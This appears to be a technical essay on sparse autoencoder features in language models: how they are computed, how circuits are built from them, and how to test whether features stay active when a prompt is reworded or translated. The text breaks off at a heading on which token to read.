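# Are sparse autoencoder features stable enough to build circuits on? Testing them under changes of prompt

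## Sparse autoencoder features and the circuits built from them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger network, usually a language model, to split those activations into parts that a person can inspect one at a time. These parts are called features, and many have a recognisable subject. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found one feature that is active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge and another on discussions of neuroscience.

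Researchers also trace which features affect which others, and which affect the output, and draw the result as a graph called a circuit. A circuit should explain how the model produces some behaviour, such as matching "has" or "have" to the subject of a sentence.

People word the same request in many ways, though, and a feature that is active for one wording may be inactive for another. A circuit that includes that feature could then describe little more than how the model handled one prompt. Measuring whether this happens often enough to matter requires first identifying which quantities in an SAE depend on the prompt and which do not.

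### The residual stream and superposition

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, each layer has two components. The attention module brings in information from other token positions. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position by itself. Both add their output to what they received. If $h$ stands for the vectors at all positions, and one leaves out the normalisation steps, layer $\ell$ computes

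$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

This running total is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the picture of a transformer as a set of components that read from the stream and add to it. After any layer, the stream equals the original token vectors plus everything the attention modules and MLPs have added so far, so we can ask what each component contributed.

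The model produces a separate activation vector at every layer and token position, so a statement about "the activation" on a prompt is incomplete unless it specifies the layer and the position. Attention carries information forward from earlier positions, so changing the start of a prompt can alter the vector at the last token even when that token stays the same.

Single neurons are hard to use as the unit of analysis because one neuron is often active for several unrelated subjects. Interpretability researchers call this polysemanticity and usually explain it by superposition, in which the model represents more features than its vectors have dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. If the model uses those, each neuron takes part in many features. There is even less reason to study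 single coordinates of the residual stream, because no operation in it treats them separately and a concept may lie along any direction.

Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even where features do not outnumber neurons, and that methods like SAEs can find interpretable features where there is no superposition. Finding interpretable features with an SAE is therefore weak evidence that the model computes with those features. They recommend treating SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition among several.

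### What the autoencoder computes

Let $x$ be the residual stream vector at one layer and one token. The SAE has a dictionary of $M$ features, with $M$ much larger than the length of $x$. Its encoder gives every feature a score, the pre-activation $\pi_i(x)$, and a selection function $\sigma$ then sets most of the scores to zero:

$$\pi(x) = W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}, \qquad f(x) = \sigma(\pi(x)).$$

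The output $f(x)$ is the sparse code, and its entry $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$. The features with an activation above zero form the active set. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum,

$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i ,$$

in which $d_i$, a column of the decoder matrix, is the direction of feature $i$. Whatever the sum fails to capture is the reconstruction error, $\varepsilon(x) = x - \hat{x}$.

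Training reduces the squared length of $\varepsilon(x)$ while keeping the number of active features small, and the two aims conflict. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations.

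The part of a vector that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct can substantially affect the model's predictions. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream. When they replaced the original vector with its reconstruction, GPT-4's prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute.

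### How an SAE selects its active features

The first SAEs for language models used the ReLU function, which keeps every positive score, together with a penalty on the sum of the activations. That penalty also lowers the activations of features that belong in the reconstruction. Newer designs avoid this problem by using a separate rule, commonly one of three, to choose which features are active.

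TopK, which Gao and colleagues introduced for language-model SAEs, keeps the $k$ highest scores at each token and sets the others to zero. The number of active features is the same at every token, however much information the token carries. Because the cutoff is by rank, whether a feature is active depends on the other features' scores as well as its own. Values of $k$ between 32 and 150 are common.

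*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) limits the number of active features across a whole batch rather than for each token. During training, the SAE keeps the $n \times k$ highest activations in a batch of $n$ tokens, so a token can have more or fewer than $k$ active features. In one of the paper's SAEs, the number ranged from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others. If this rule were kept after training, a token's active features would depend on the other text in the batch, so Bussmann and colleagues replace it with a single threshold for all features. They estimate the threshold by averaging the lowest activation kept in each batch over many batches.

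JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, has a learned threshold $\theta_i$ for each feature:

$$f_i(x) = \begin{cases} \pi_i(x) & \text{if } \pi_i(x) > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A feature's score is often slightly positive when the feature is absent, and ReLU lets those small values through. Lowering all the scores would remove them, but would also understate the feature wherever it is present. A threshold sets the small values to zero and leaves the large ones unchanged, which separates detecting whether a feature is active from estimating how strongly it is active.

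The table applies the three rules to invented scores for four features at one token. Each cell gives the resulting activation.

| Feature | Score | TopK, $k=2$ | BatchTopK in use, threshold 2.5 | JumpReLU, with the feature's own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 (threshold 1.0) |
| B | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 0 (threshold 3.5) |
| C | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 (threshold 2.0) |
| D | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 (threshold 0.5) |

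Suppose a new wording lowers B's score from 3.1 to 2.9 and leaves the others alone. Under TopK, B drops out and C becomes active, although C's score hasn't changed. The active set does not change under either threshold rule. Researchers tend to use public SAEs, so their choice of model often determines the rule. Gemma Scope, for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses JumpReLU, and Llama Scope, for Llama 3.1 8B, uses TopK. A feature that drops out in a TopK dictionary may therefore need a different explanation from one that drops out in a JumpReLU dictionary, because its margin to the TopK cutoff depends on other features.

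### Two meanings of "feature vector"

The phrase "feature vector" can mean two things here. Templeton and colleagues use it, interchangeably with "feature direction", for the decoder column $d_i$ scaled to length one. Elsewhere in machine learning, it means the list of values that describes one input, which in an SAE would be the sparse code $f(x)$. Changing the prompt can change $f(x)$ but not $d_i$, which is fixed after training.

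A feature's direction does not change with the prompt, because the encoder, the decoder and any thresholds are fixed after training. Comparing the decoder column of feature 4,012 on two prompts will always give perfect similarity, since it compares a vector with itself. A new prompt can change $x$, and through $x$ the sparse code, which records which features are active and how strongly. If a feature is active on a prompt but not on its paraphrase, its direction is still in the dictionary, with a coefficient of zero. Only retraining the SAE can change the direction. A second run from another random start does give a partly different dictionary, but that is a separate problem from sensitivity to the prompt.

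### From features to a causal circuit

A circuit is a subgraph of the model's computation. Its nodes are components or features, and its edges represent the influence of one node on another. The nodes in older circuits were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, which are about as hard to interpret as neurons. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses SAE features as nodes instead.

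Building a circuit starts with a behaviour and a metric for it. For subject-verb agreement, Marks and colleagues used pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The metric $m$ was the difference between the log probabilities of two verb forms, for instance "are" and "is". They ran two small open models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, on these pairs, with SAEs on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream. The SAEs split each activation into feature activations plus an error term, all of which become candidate nodes. The error term gets its own node because the model uses it, and a graph without it would represent a degraded copy of the model.

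Next comes an estimate of how much each node matters. The basic test is patching: run the model on the first prompt, but give one node the value it has on the second prompt, and see how far the metric moves. For a node $a$ this is the indirect effect,

$$\mathrm{IE}(a) = m\big(x_{\mathrm{clean}} \mid a = a_{\mathrm{patch}}\big) - m(x_{\mathrm{clean}}),$$

where $x_{\mathrm{clean}}$ is now the first prompt as a whole. If there is no second prompt, one can ablate the node instead, which means removing its contribution by setting it to zero or to an average. Testing every feature separately would take far too many runs, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients. The simplest estimate is

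$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(a) = \nabla_a m \cdot (a_{\mathrm{patch}} - a_{\mathrm{clean}}),$$

which needs two forward passes and one backward pass for all nodes together. It underestimates effects in the earliest layers, and for their experiments they used a costlier version that averages the gradient over ten points between the two values.

If a feature is inactive on both prompts, the last factor in the formula, the difference, is zero, and so is the feature's score, whatever the feature does on other text. Zero-ablation on a single prompt likewise gives a score of zero to any feature that is inactive on that prompt. This matters for stability because a feature can enter the circuit only if it is active on at least one of the prompts used to find the circuit.

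Marks and colleagues then averaged the scores over the dataset, kept the nodes above a threshold, and estimated and filtered the edges in a similar way. To check the result they replaced every node outside the circuit $C$ with its average value and computed the circuit's faithfulness,

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every node averaged out. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the whole model. About 100 nodes accounted for most of the behaviour in Pythia-70M and about 500 in Gemma-2-2B. With neurons as nodes it took around 1,500 and 50,000 to reach half.

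Those figures have two limitations. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model, so part of what the circuits explain depends on nodes that nobody can interpret. The evaluation also left out the first third of each circuit, because early components mostly process specific tokens and the test sentences contained different tokens from the sentences used for discovery. The scores therefore don't cover the layers where a change of words would have its most direct effect.

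Feature circuits can still be useful in practice. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, and it learned to rely on gender. They traced its circuit in Pythia-70M, inspected the circuit's 67 features and ablated the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while the share of outputs that matched gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. Ablating randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

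Attribution graphs, the other main method, use transcoders instead of SAEs. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP and predicts its output through a sparse code, so its features describe a step of computation, whereas an SAE's features describe a state. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can add to the MLP outputs of all later layers. They fixed the attention patterns at their values for one prompt and added error terms, so that the replacement matched the original model exactly on that prompt and they could calculate the direct effect of one feature on another. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool for this method, calculates these effects only for features with non-zero activation. Barez and colleagues report that when the transcoder replaced the MLPs without the fixed attention patterns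 and error terms, the model's top prediction stayed the same on only about half of the test prompts.

Such a graph describes a single prompt. Barez and colleagues call this query-level circuit discovery and distinguish it from task-level discovery, which averages over a dataset, as the agreement circuits do. Averaging reduces the effect of quirks in individual prompts, but only within the range of wordings in the dataset.

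### Use in laboratories in 2026

The June issue of *Circuits Updates* (2026), Anthropic's series of informal research notes, describes how its researchers usually apply SAEs in safety work. They find transcripts in which a model behaves in a worrying way, look for important features that are active there, and then use those features to monitor other transcripts or build attribution graphs. This is difficult in practice because even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, and many features track syntax or the particular tokens in which the model phrased a decision. As one remedy, the researchers are testing an SAE trained on the average of the residual stream over a whole turn of conversation. A model acting as judge preferred this SAE's features 77% of the time as a full description of a turn, but they were worse than per-token features at telling one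 turn from another.

The May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a case in which the usual labels failed. Two transcoder features, both apparently about green, were active on the same token of a prompt asking for the colour of grass. Inhibiting one of them changed the answer from green to red, and inhibiting the other did nothing. The second feature was connected to later features for hexadecimal colour codes. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting this second feature changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

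## Why check stability before tracing a circuit

In the example with the two green features, inhibiting the hex-code feature did nothing on one prompt and changed the answer on another. If the researchers had tried only the first prompt, they might have concluded that the feature had no effect. An intervention gives a result for the prompts tested, and how far that result extends to other prompts depends partly on where the feature is active. This is the basic reason to measure how stable features are before tracing causes through them.

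### Song's order of work

Song (2026), in *Understanding Language Models 2*, summed up one version of the argument as "stable variables first, identifiable structure second, interventions third". A researcher who follows this order first trains the SAE more than once and checks that the runs find the same features. The researcher then builds a statistical model of which features influence which. The structure is identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions together allow only one structure, apart from trivial differences such as the numbering of the features. In one of Song's examples, features for nationalities, such as "Japanese", influence features for the nouns that tend to follow. Finally, the researcher intervenes on the language model to test the estimated influences.

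If two SAEs trained on the same activations have very different dictionaries, a circuit built from one of them may be a product of that SAE's random initialization. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) proposed a score for agreement between training runs. They call such agreement a necessary condition for trusting a feature, though not a full causal guarantee.

A feature can appear in multiple training runs and still be unstable across prompts. For example, two runs could both find a feature for the word "purchase" that switches off when the prompt says "buy". Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* that an explanation or intervention is hard to reproduce if its feature disappears when the same meaning is expressed in different words. Similarly, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*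 that a claim about why a model fails is testable only if it names "a stable causal unit". They also observe that the same intervention often has different effects on similar inputs.

That stable features would be desirable is hardly in dispute. Whether one should measure stability *before* tracing depends on what goes wrong otherwise.

### Ablating an inactive feature

To ablate feature $i$ at one token by setting it to zero, one subtracts its contribution from the residual stream:

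$$x' = x - f_i(x)\,d_i .$$

If the feature is inactive, $f_i(x) = 0$ and $x' = x$, so ablating it does not change the rest of the computation or the output, however important the feature may be on other text.

Suppose a researcher finds a feature on one prompt, and zeroing it sharply lowers the model's preference for the right answer. On a paraphrase, zeroing the same feature has no effect. If the feature was already inactive there, zeroing it could not change anything, so the result is no evidence about whether the model uses a different mechanism. The model may have computed almost the same vector as before, with the feature's score now just below the cutoff.

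Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how abrupt such changes are in TopK SAEs. Instead of paraphrasing prompts, Li intervened on the model by zeroing one feature and looked at the sparse code one layer later. When a feature entered or left the active set, its activation typically moved 6 to 10 times as far as its score, because the activation jumped between zero and a value near the cutoff. Decoded back into the residual stream, these entries and exits amounted to a larger change than the model had made. A sparse code can thus exaggerate a small change in the underlying vector, and there is no obvious reason this should happen only with interventions.

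Dropout also distorts the usual tests of a whole circuit. Suppose a node drops out on the paraphrase and a similar feature outside the circuit takes its place. The faithfulness test averages out that feature along with everything else outside the circuit, so the score falls. The reverse test ablates the circuit and keeps the rest, but the inactive node contributes nothing to remove, so the behaviour survives. The circuit then looks both insufficient and unnecessary, even if the model's computation has hardly changed.

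Replacing the feature with its average activation avoids the null edit, but on a prompt where the feature is inactive, it adds some of the feature to the residual stream. Any change in the output then shows the effect of inserting the feature, not what the feature contributed on that prompt.

The simplest remedy is to record whether the feature was active each time. For zero-ablation, the average effect over a set of paraphrases is

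$$\text{average effect} = s \times e,$$

where $s$ is the share of paraphrases on which the feature is active and $e$ is its average effect on those. An average of 0.3 could come from a feature that is active 30% of the time with an effect of 1, or from one that is always active with an effect of 0.3. Someone who wants to monitor a model would treat these two features very differently, and the average alone doesn't distinguish them.

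### Losses across several features

Most circuits need more than one feature. If each of $n$ features is active on a paraphrase with probability $s_i$, and the features are independent, all of them are active with probability

$$P(\text{all active}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} s_i .$$

Four features with a sensitivity of 0.6 are all active only about 13% of the time, since $0.6^4 \approx 0.13$. That sensitivity is plausible for rarely active features, because Huang and colleagues' averages for such features in GPT-2 mostly lay between about 0.47 and 0.65. The table shows how quickly the product falls for larger circuits, up to about the size of Marks and colleagues' agreement circuit in Pythia-70M.

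| Sensitivity of each feature | 4 features | 10 features | 100 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 13% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 0.95 | 81% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 96% | 90% | 37% |

The four features are probably not independent, however. All features at one layer and token are computed from the same vector, so a paraphrase that barely changes the vector will tend to leave them all active, and one that changes it a lot may switch off several together. If the four always switch off together, all four are active for 60% of paraphrases. TopK can have the opposite effect on features near the cutoff, because one feature entering the top k can push another out. If every paraphrase switches off at least one of the four, they are never all active, even though each has a sensitivity of 0.6.

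Features in different layers also depend on each other. In five public pairs of TopK SAEs, Li found that zeroing one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74 to 89% of cases. That figure counts any feature turning on or off, so a particular feature in a circuit may well have stayed active. Weakening the feature by a tenth changed the next layer's active features in only 19 to 25% of cases. Still, the result makes it hard to treat dropouts along a path through the model as independent, so it is better to count the paraphrases on which all the features are active than to multiply their sensitivities.

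One argument against measuring everything first is that the product is the right quantity only if the circuit needs all four features. If any one of them were enough, the circuit would still have an active part on about 97% of paraphrases, again assuming independence. Which case applies depends on how the features are connected, which tracing the circuit would show.

### Noisy measurement and weak correlations

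Psychologists have long dealt with a related problem in questionnaires and tests. In classical test theory, an observed score $X$ is the sum of a true score $T$ and random error $E$. Reliability, as Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, defines it, is the share of the variance that comes from the true scores:

$$\rho_X = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T)+\mathrm{Var}(E)} .$$

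Random error increases the variance of $X$ without increasing its covariance with another measure $Y$, so it weakens their correlation. Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, give the standard formula,

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_X\,\rho_Y}.$$

If $X$ has a reliability of 0.5 and $Y$ is measured perfectly, a perfect correlation between them will appear as only $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$. If both measures have a reliability of 0.5, it will appear as 0.5.

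One could apply this to an SAE by wording each of a hundred questions in several ways and recording a feature's activation every time. Differences between questions then correspond to the true score, and differences between wordings of the same question correspond to the error. If half the variance comes from wording, the activation can correlate at most about 0.71 with anything that depends only on the question. A researcher looking for features related to some behaviour could easily underrate such a feature.

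The analogy has limits. Reliability, unlike sensitivity, depends on how much the true scores differ. A feature that is equally active on every prompt has a sensitivity of 1, but its reliability can't be calculated because its activity doesn't vary. Wording also differs from random noise because the same change of words may affect both the feature and the model's answer, so the two can correlate more strongly than the formula allows.

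The analogy also fits circuits inferred from correlations better than circuits found by ablation. A feature in a circuit is a mediator, a step through which the input affects the output. *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis*, a simulation study from epidemiology, found that random error in a mediator makes conventional methods underestimate the effect that passes through it. Those methods infer the effect from observed values, as correlational methods for finding circuits do. Ablation sets a feature's value directly, so this bias affects it less.

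Low reliability need not rule a measure out. Ellis (2012), in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, points out that more data can make up for it. In one of his examples, detecting a difference between two groups takes 42 participants with a perfectly reliable measure and 388 with a reliability of 0.1. One can also correct an estimate for unreliability, provided one knows the reliability; it does not have to be high. Averaging helps too. If $k$ comparable measurements each have reliability $\rho$, their average has reliability

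$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

If an activation has a reliability of 0.5, averaging it over four wordings would raise the reliability to 0.8 and the highest possible correlation from 0.71 to 0.89. This is a good reason to measure stability early, but not to discard every feature that scores badly.

### When a feature should drop out

Some features track wording, and they ought to switch off when the wording changes. A feature that detects the word "please", for example, should be inactive on a paraphrase that omits it. Huang and colleagues concede that some rare features may encode details of vocabulary or grammar that a paraphrase removes.

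Translation is an even clearer case, because a circuit for answering in French should contain features that are inactive when the model answers in English. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages and found highly similar features across languages, but language-specific decoding. Keeping only features active in both languages would remove the part of the circuit that produces the French words.

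This objection is a strong reason not to filter features by stability, but only a weak reason not to measure it. A circuit that includes the "please" feature describes how the model handles requests containing "please", and should be described that way. The researcher can also test whether the feature tracks "please" by keeping the word and changing the rest of the sentence. If it does, the feature should stay active.

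The right response is less clear if the model computes differently for different wordings. It might add two numbers in one way when they appear as digits and in another when they appear as words. If a feature then dropped out when the wording changed, that would be a real finding about the model. The parts may also change while the procedure stays the same. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model size although the components carrying it out changed. A researcher who insisted on stable features could reject a correct explanation because it applies at a higher level.

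A dropout looks the same in the stability scores whether the model has switched to another method or a score has slipped just below a cutoff. To find out which happened, one has to trace the circuit on both wordings and compare what the parts do. The stability test should therefore include some tracing, so Song's order cannot be a strict sequence when the question is about prompts. The scores can still show which prompts need a second trace.

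### Intervening first

One objection to checking stability first is that it would be quicker to trace the circuit and then check its nodes. A dictionary may hold tens of thousands of features or more, while a circuit may need a few dozen, so testing them all seems wasteful. A stability filter might also remove a feature that matters a great deal on the prompts where it is active. And only an intervention shows whether the model uses a feature, since a feature can be active on every paraphrase without affecting the answer.

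Hu and colleagues give this position some theoretical support. They hold that every inference about a mechanism depends on how one measures, but they don't prescribe a fixed sequence of steps. In their scheme, researchers look for what stays constant across conditions after working out how the parts fit together, and what they find can lead them to reconsider whether features were the right parts.

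Tracing a circuit before checking stability does no harm as long as researchers check whether the feature was active on a paraphrase before they interpret a failed ablation there. This check takes little compute. According to Huang and colleagues, reporting sensitivity requires one pass over the paraphrases for each evaluation set.

Editing an active feature can still give misleading results. Hu and colleagues cite work showing that when an attention head is ablated, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies from input to input. A smaller effect on a paraphrase might therefore mean that the feature matters less there, or that the rest of the model compensated more. Checking that the feature is active rules out an edit that changes nothing, but it cannot separate these two explanations.

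### Neurons instead of SAE features

If SAE features are so sensitive to a cutoff, one could use the model's own neurons instead. Marks and colleagues' results seemed to rule this out, since their neuron circuits were much larger than their feature circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that much of this gap came from where the neurons were read. Earlier comparisons used the output of the MLP, after its last matrix has mixed the neurons. Reading the neurons just before that matrix made the circuits about 100 times smaller in Llama 3.1 8B.

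Arora and colleagues also used a different gradient method, RelP, which treats the model's nonlinear operations as linear for a given prompt and needs only one backward pass. On the same kind of subject-verb agreement task, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the behaviour. A circuit built on neurons needs no trained dictionary and has no reconstruction error. Neurons also have no TopK cutoff, so a small change in the input can't make a neuron's activation jump the way Li describes.

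Given these advantages, anyone proposing an SAE circuit should probably compare it with a neuron circuit, but neuron circuits need stability checks too. A researcher still has to choose which neurons matter, usually with a threshold on their estimated effects, and Arora and colleagues note that both the nodes and the connections "may be input-dependent". For each agreement task, they found the circuit on 300 pairs of sentences and tested it on 40 held-out pairs from the same templates. This is good evidence that the circuit holds across different nouns and verbs, but much weaker evidence that it holds across different ways of wording a request.

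Their study of state capitals has a similar limit. Across 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", changing the activation of a single neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. The neuron's effect was consistent across cities, but the questions all shared one style. The circuits are also large. The one for the Dallas question had 257 neurons, from which the researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and they acknowledge that fairly complete neuron circuits are still too large for a person to interpret easily.

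### Claims about one prompt and general claims

How much stability a circuit needs depends on the claim it has to support. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal, where a model declines a harmful request, to show how easily claims can go beyond the evidence. If changing an activation changes how often the model refuses, the experiment supports a claim about the prompts and conditions tested. It doesn't establish that the experiment has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the same change would work against a new jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusal.

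| Claim | Evidence about stability |
|---|---|
| On this prompt, the feature contributed to the answer | None across wordings; the feature must be active here |
| On this set of prompts, ablating the circuit changes the answer | How often the nodes are active across the set |
| The model performs the task with this circuit, however one words the request | Nodes active together on new wordings, or proof that other features take over the same roles |

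An attribution graph describes a single prompt, so it supports the first kind of claim. That may be all someone needs to investigate why a model gave one particular harmful answer, and a feature that switches off under paraphrase can still be part of a correct explanation. The difficulty arises when a feature has a general name, like the feature for harmful requests that Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) use as an example in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. Studying this feature can show how the model processes harmful requests in general if it is active on all of them, but if it is active on only some, it mainly gives insight into the inputs that activate it.

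Even on a single prompt, an intervention can activate features that were inactive, and an attribution graph misses these because it includes only active features. In a pair of Pythia-70M SAEs, Li used such a graph to predict how zeroing one feature would change the next layer's code. The median error was 74% of the size of the true change. Applying the TopK rule again to the predicted scores reduced it to 12%. On subject-verb agreement, however, the corrected codes gave worse predictions of the model's output, so knowing exactly which features switch on and off was not enough to predict what the model would do.

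## Choosing the prompt variants and the token to read

How to interpret a dropout depends on what changed between the two versions of the prompt and on the token at which the researcher read the features. A poor choice of either can produce dropouts even when the model processes both versions the same way, or hide dropouts when it processes them differently.

### Kinds of change

The table lists common prompt changes roughly in order of how much of the text they affect, with "How do I return a jacket I bought last week?" as the example request.

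| Change | Example | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | Leave out the question mark | Whether the feature survives when every word stays | Whether it depends on particular words |
| One synonym | "purchased" for "bought" | Whether it depends on that word | Whether it depends on any other word |
| Full paraphrase | "I'd like to send back last week's jacket. What are the steps?" | Whether it survives new words and grammar together | Which of the changes caused a dropout |
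| New sentence frame | "Tell me about returning a jacket I bought last week" | Whether it depends on the surrounding phrase | Whether it tracks the repeated words or their meaning |
| Irrelevant context | "It rained on Monday." before the request | Whether unrelated earlier text interferes | Whether it survives rewording |
| Format wrapper | "Question:" before the request, "Answer:" after it | Whether it depends on layout | Whether it survives rewording |
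| Script or language | The request in French | Whether it survives when almost no words are shared | Whether a dropout comes from the new words or from the model's weaker grasp of the language |

The size of an edit does not reliably predict how much it changes the sparse code. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) compared six kinds of edit and found that replacing a word disturbed the active features less than adding punctuation did. Reporting each kind separately is therefore better than averaging them into one score.

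Translation usually changes vocabulary and grammar together, and sometimes the script too. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) separates script from language using Serbian, which can be written in either Latin or Cyrillic letters. A fixed rule converts one into the other, so the script can change while every word stays the same. Comparing Serbian with Russian, both in Cyrillic, changes the language but keeps the script.

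A category's name doesn't guarantee that its variants keep the meaning. One of Mei and Ma's word replacements turns a sentence about Maya buying concert tickets into one about Olivia. The topic and grammar stay the same, but a feature for the name Maya should no longer activate.

### Checking that the meaning stays the same

Researchers usually ask a language model to write the paraphrases and then check them. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o write two for each of 150 texts, reviewed them by hand and kept 295 of the 300. Karne gave Claude Opus 4.6 stricter instructions, telling it to keep names and numbers and not to strengthen or weaken a claim, for instance by turning "sometimes" into "often". A program then rejected any candidate that scored below 0.80 for similarity on LaBSE, a model that places sentences with similar meanings close together.

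Native speakers judged that 11 of the 300 English paraphrases and 74 of the 300 Serbian ones had changed the meaning, although all of them had passed the similarity filter. Most corrections took only one to three words. Some of the Serbian cases were matters of judgement, since the two reviewers agreed on 77% of the items they both saw. Still, a paraphrase can change the claim and score high on similarity, and the risk seems greater in languages that the paraphrasing model writes less well.

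Reviewers who know that a feature dropped out may look harder for a difference in meaning. Tian and colleagues avoided this with a blind test. They had a language model write new texts, rather than paraphrases, that resembled the examples on which a feature is active. Annotators then compared 102 texts with such examples without knowing where each text came from. Of these, 62 were generated texts on which the feature had stayed inactive, 24 were real texts that activated it, and 16 came from unrelated features. The annotators rated 79% of the generated texts "indistinguishable" from the examples, against 83% of the real ones, and rated every unrelated text at most "weakly related". So most of these failures came from the feature rather than the text. The test covered only easily interpreted features, for which people can judge similarity most reliably.

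### Variants that change the meaning

A feature that is active on every text passes any stability test. To detect such features, the test set also needs texts with a different meaning.

Pairs of unrelated sentences provide a baseline by showing how many active features two sentences share even when their meanings differ. In Karne's earlier study, *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026), pairs of unrelated English sentences shared 35% of their active features in the smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, while paraphrases shared 63%. Without the baseline, the 63% would make the features seem more stable under paraphrase than they are. The unrelated sentence should match the original in language, script and length, because these can also affect which features are active. Karne's later study matched length to within three words.

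An unrelated sentence differs in both vocabulary and meaning, however, so it can't show which one a feature responds to. Testing this requires sentences with the same words but different meanings, such as "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog". A feature that represents who did the chasing should respond differently to these two sentences.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) used a related contrast on features that seemed to track reasoning, inserting a few of the tokens that most activated each feature into text that contained no reasoning. This significantly raised the activation of 45 to 90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. A feature that mainly responds to a word like "therefore" could remain active on every paraphrase that keeps the word, and a test without this contrast would count it as a stable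 reasoning feature.

### Selecting on some variants and testing on others

Suppose an SAE has 1,000 features that are each active on 60% of paraphrases, and a researcher keeps the ones that are active on all five paraphrases tried. If the paraphrases are independent, about 78 features will pass, since $0.6^5 \approx 0.078$. These features look stable, but they will be active on only 60% of new paraphrases. The researcher therefore has to choose features on one set of paraphrases and measure their stability on another.

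The same applies to choosing a method. Huang and colleagues compared several ways of training SAEs to keep rare features active on paraphrases. The best one raised sensitivity by 12.3 percentage points on the texts they had used for the comparison, but by only 8.8 points on 856 new ones. Ordinary SAEs, trained without the method, were also less sensitive on the new texts (0.47 instead of 0.58). Nobody had tuned these SAEs to the first set, so their drop suggests that sensitivity depends heavily on the texts used to measure it.

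All variants of one text should go into the same set, because otherwise the test repeats much of the wording that the researcher used for selection. How far the result extends also depends on what the researcher holds out. In their tests of safety classifiers, Mei and Ma selected features on one example of each operation, such as a particular way of adding context, and tested them on two other examples of the same operation. Success on those examples supports a claim about similar edits to the same prompt, but not about a new kind of edit.

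Karne chose features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, then tested them on Serbian, which was held out from selection. The comparison figures came from an English paraphrase and the original Russian sentence, which are closer to the texts used for selection, so Karne treats the gap between Serbian and the other two languages as an upper bound.

Repeating the selection on reworded texts is a weaker check. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) did this for features related to five personality traits, with 500 pairs of texts per trait, and the chosen features still met the original criteria. But the feature for openness was not very specific to that trait, since it was active on 113 of the texts meant to lack openness, compared with 208 of those meant to show it.

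### Which token to read

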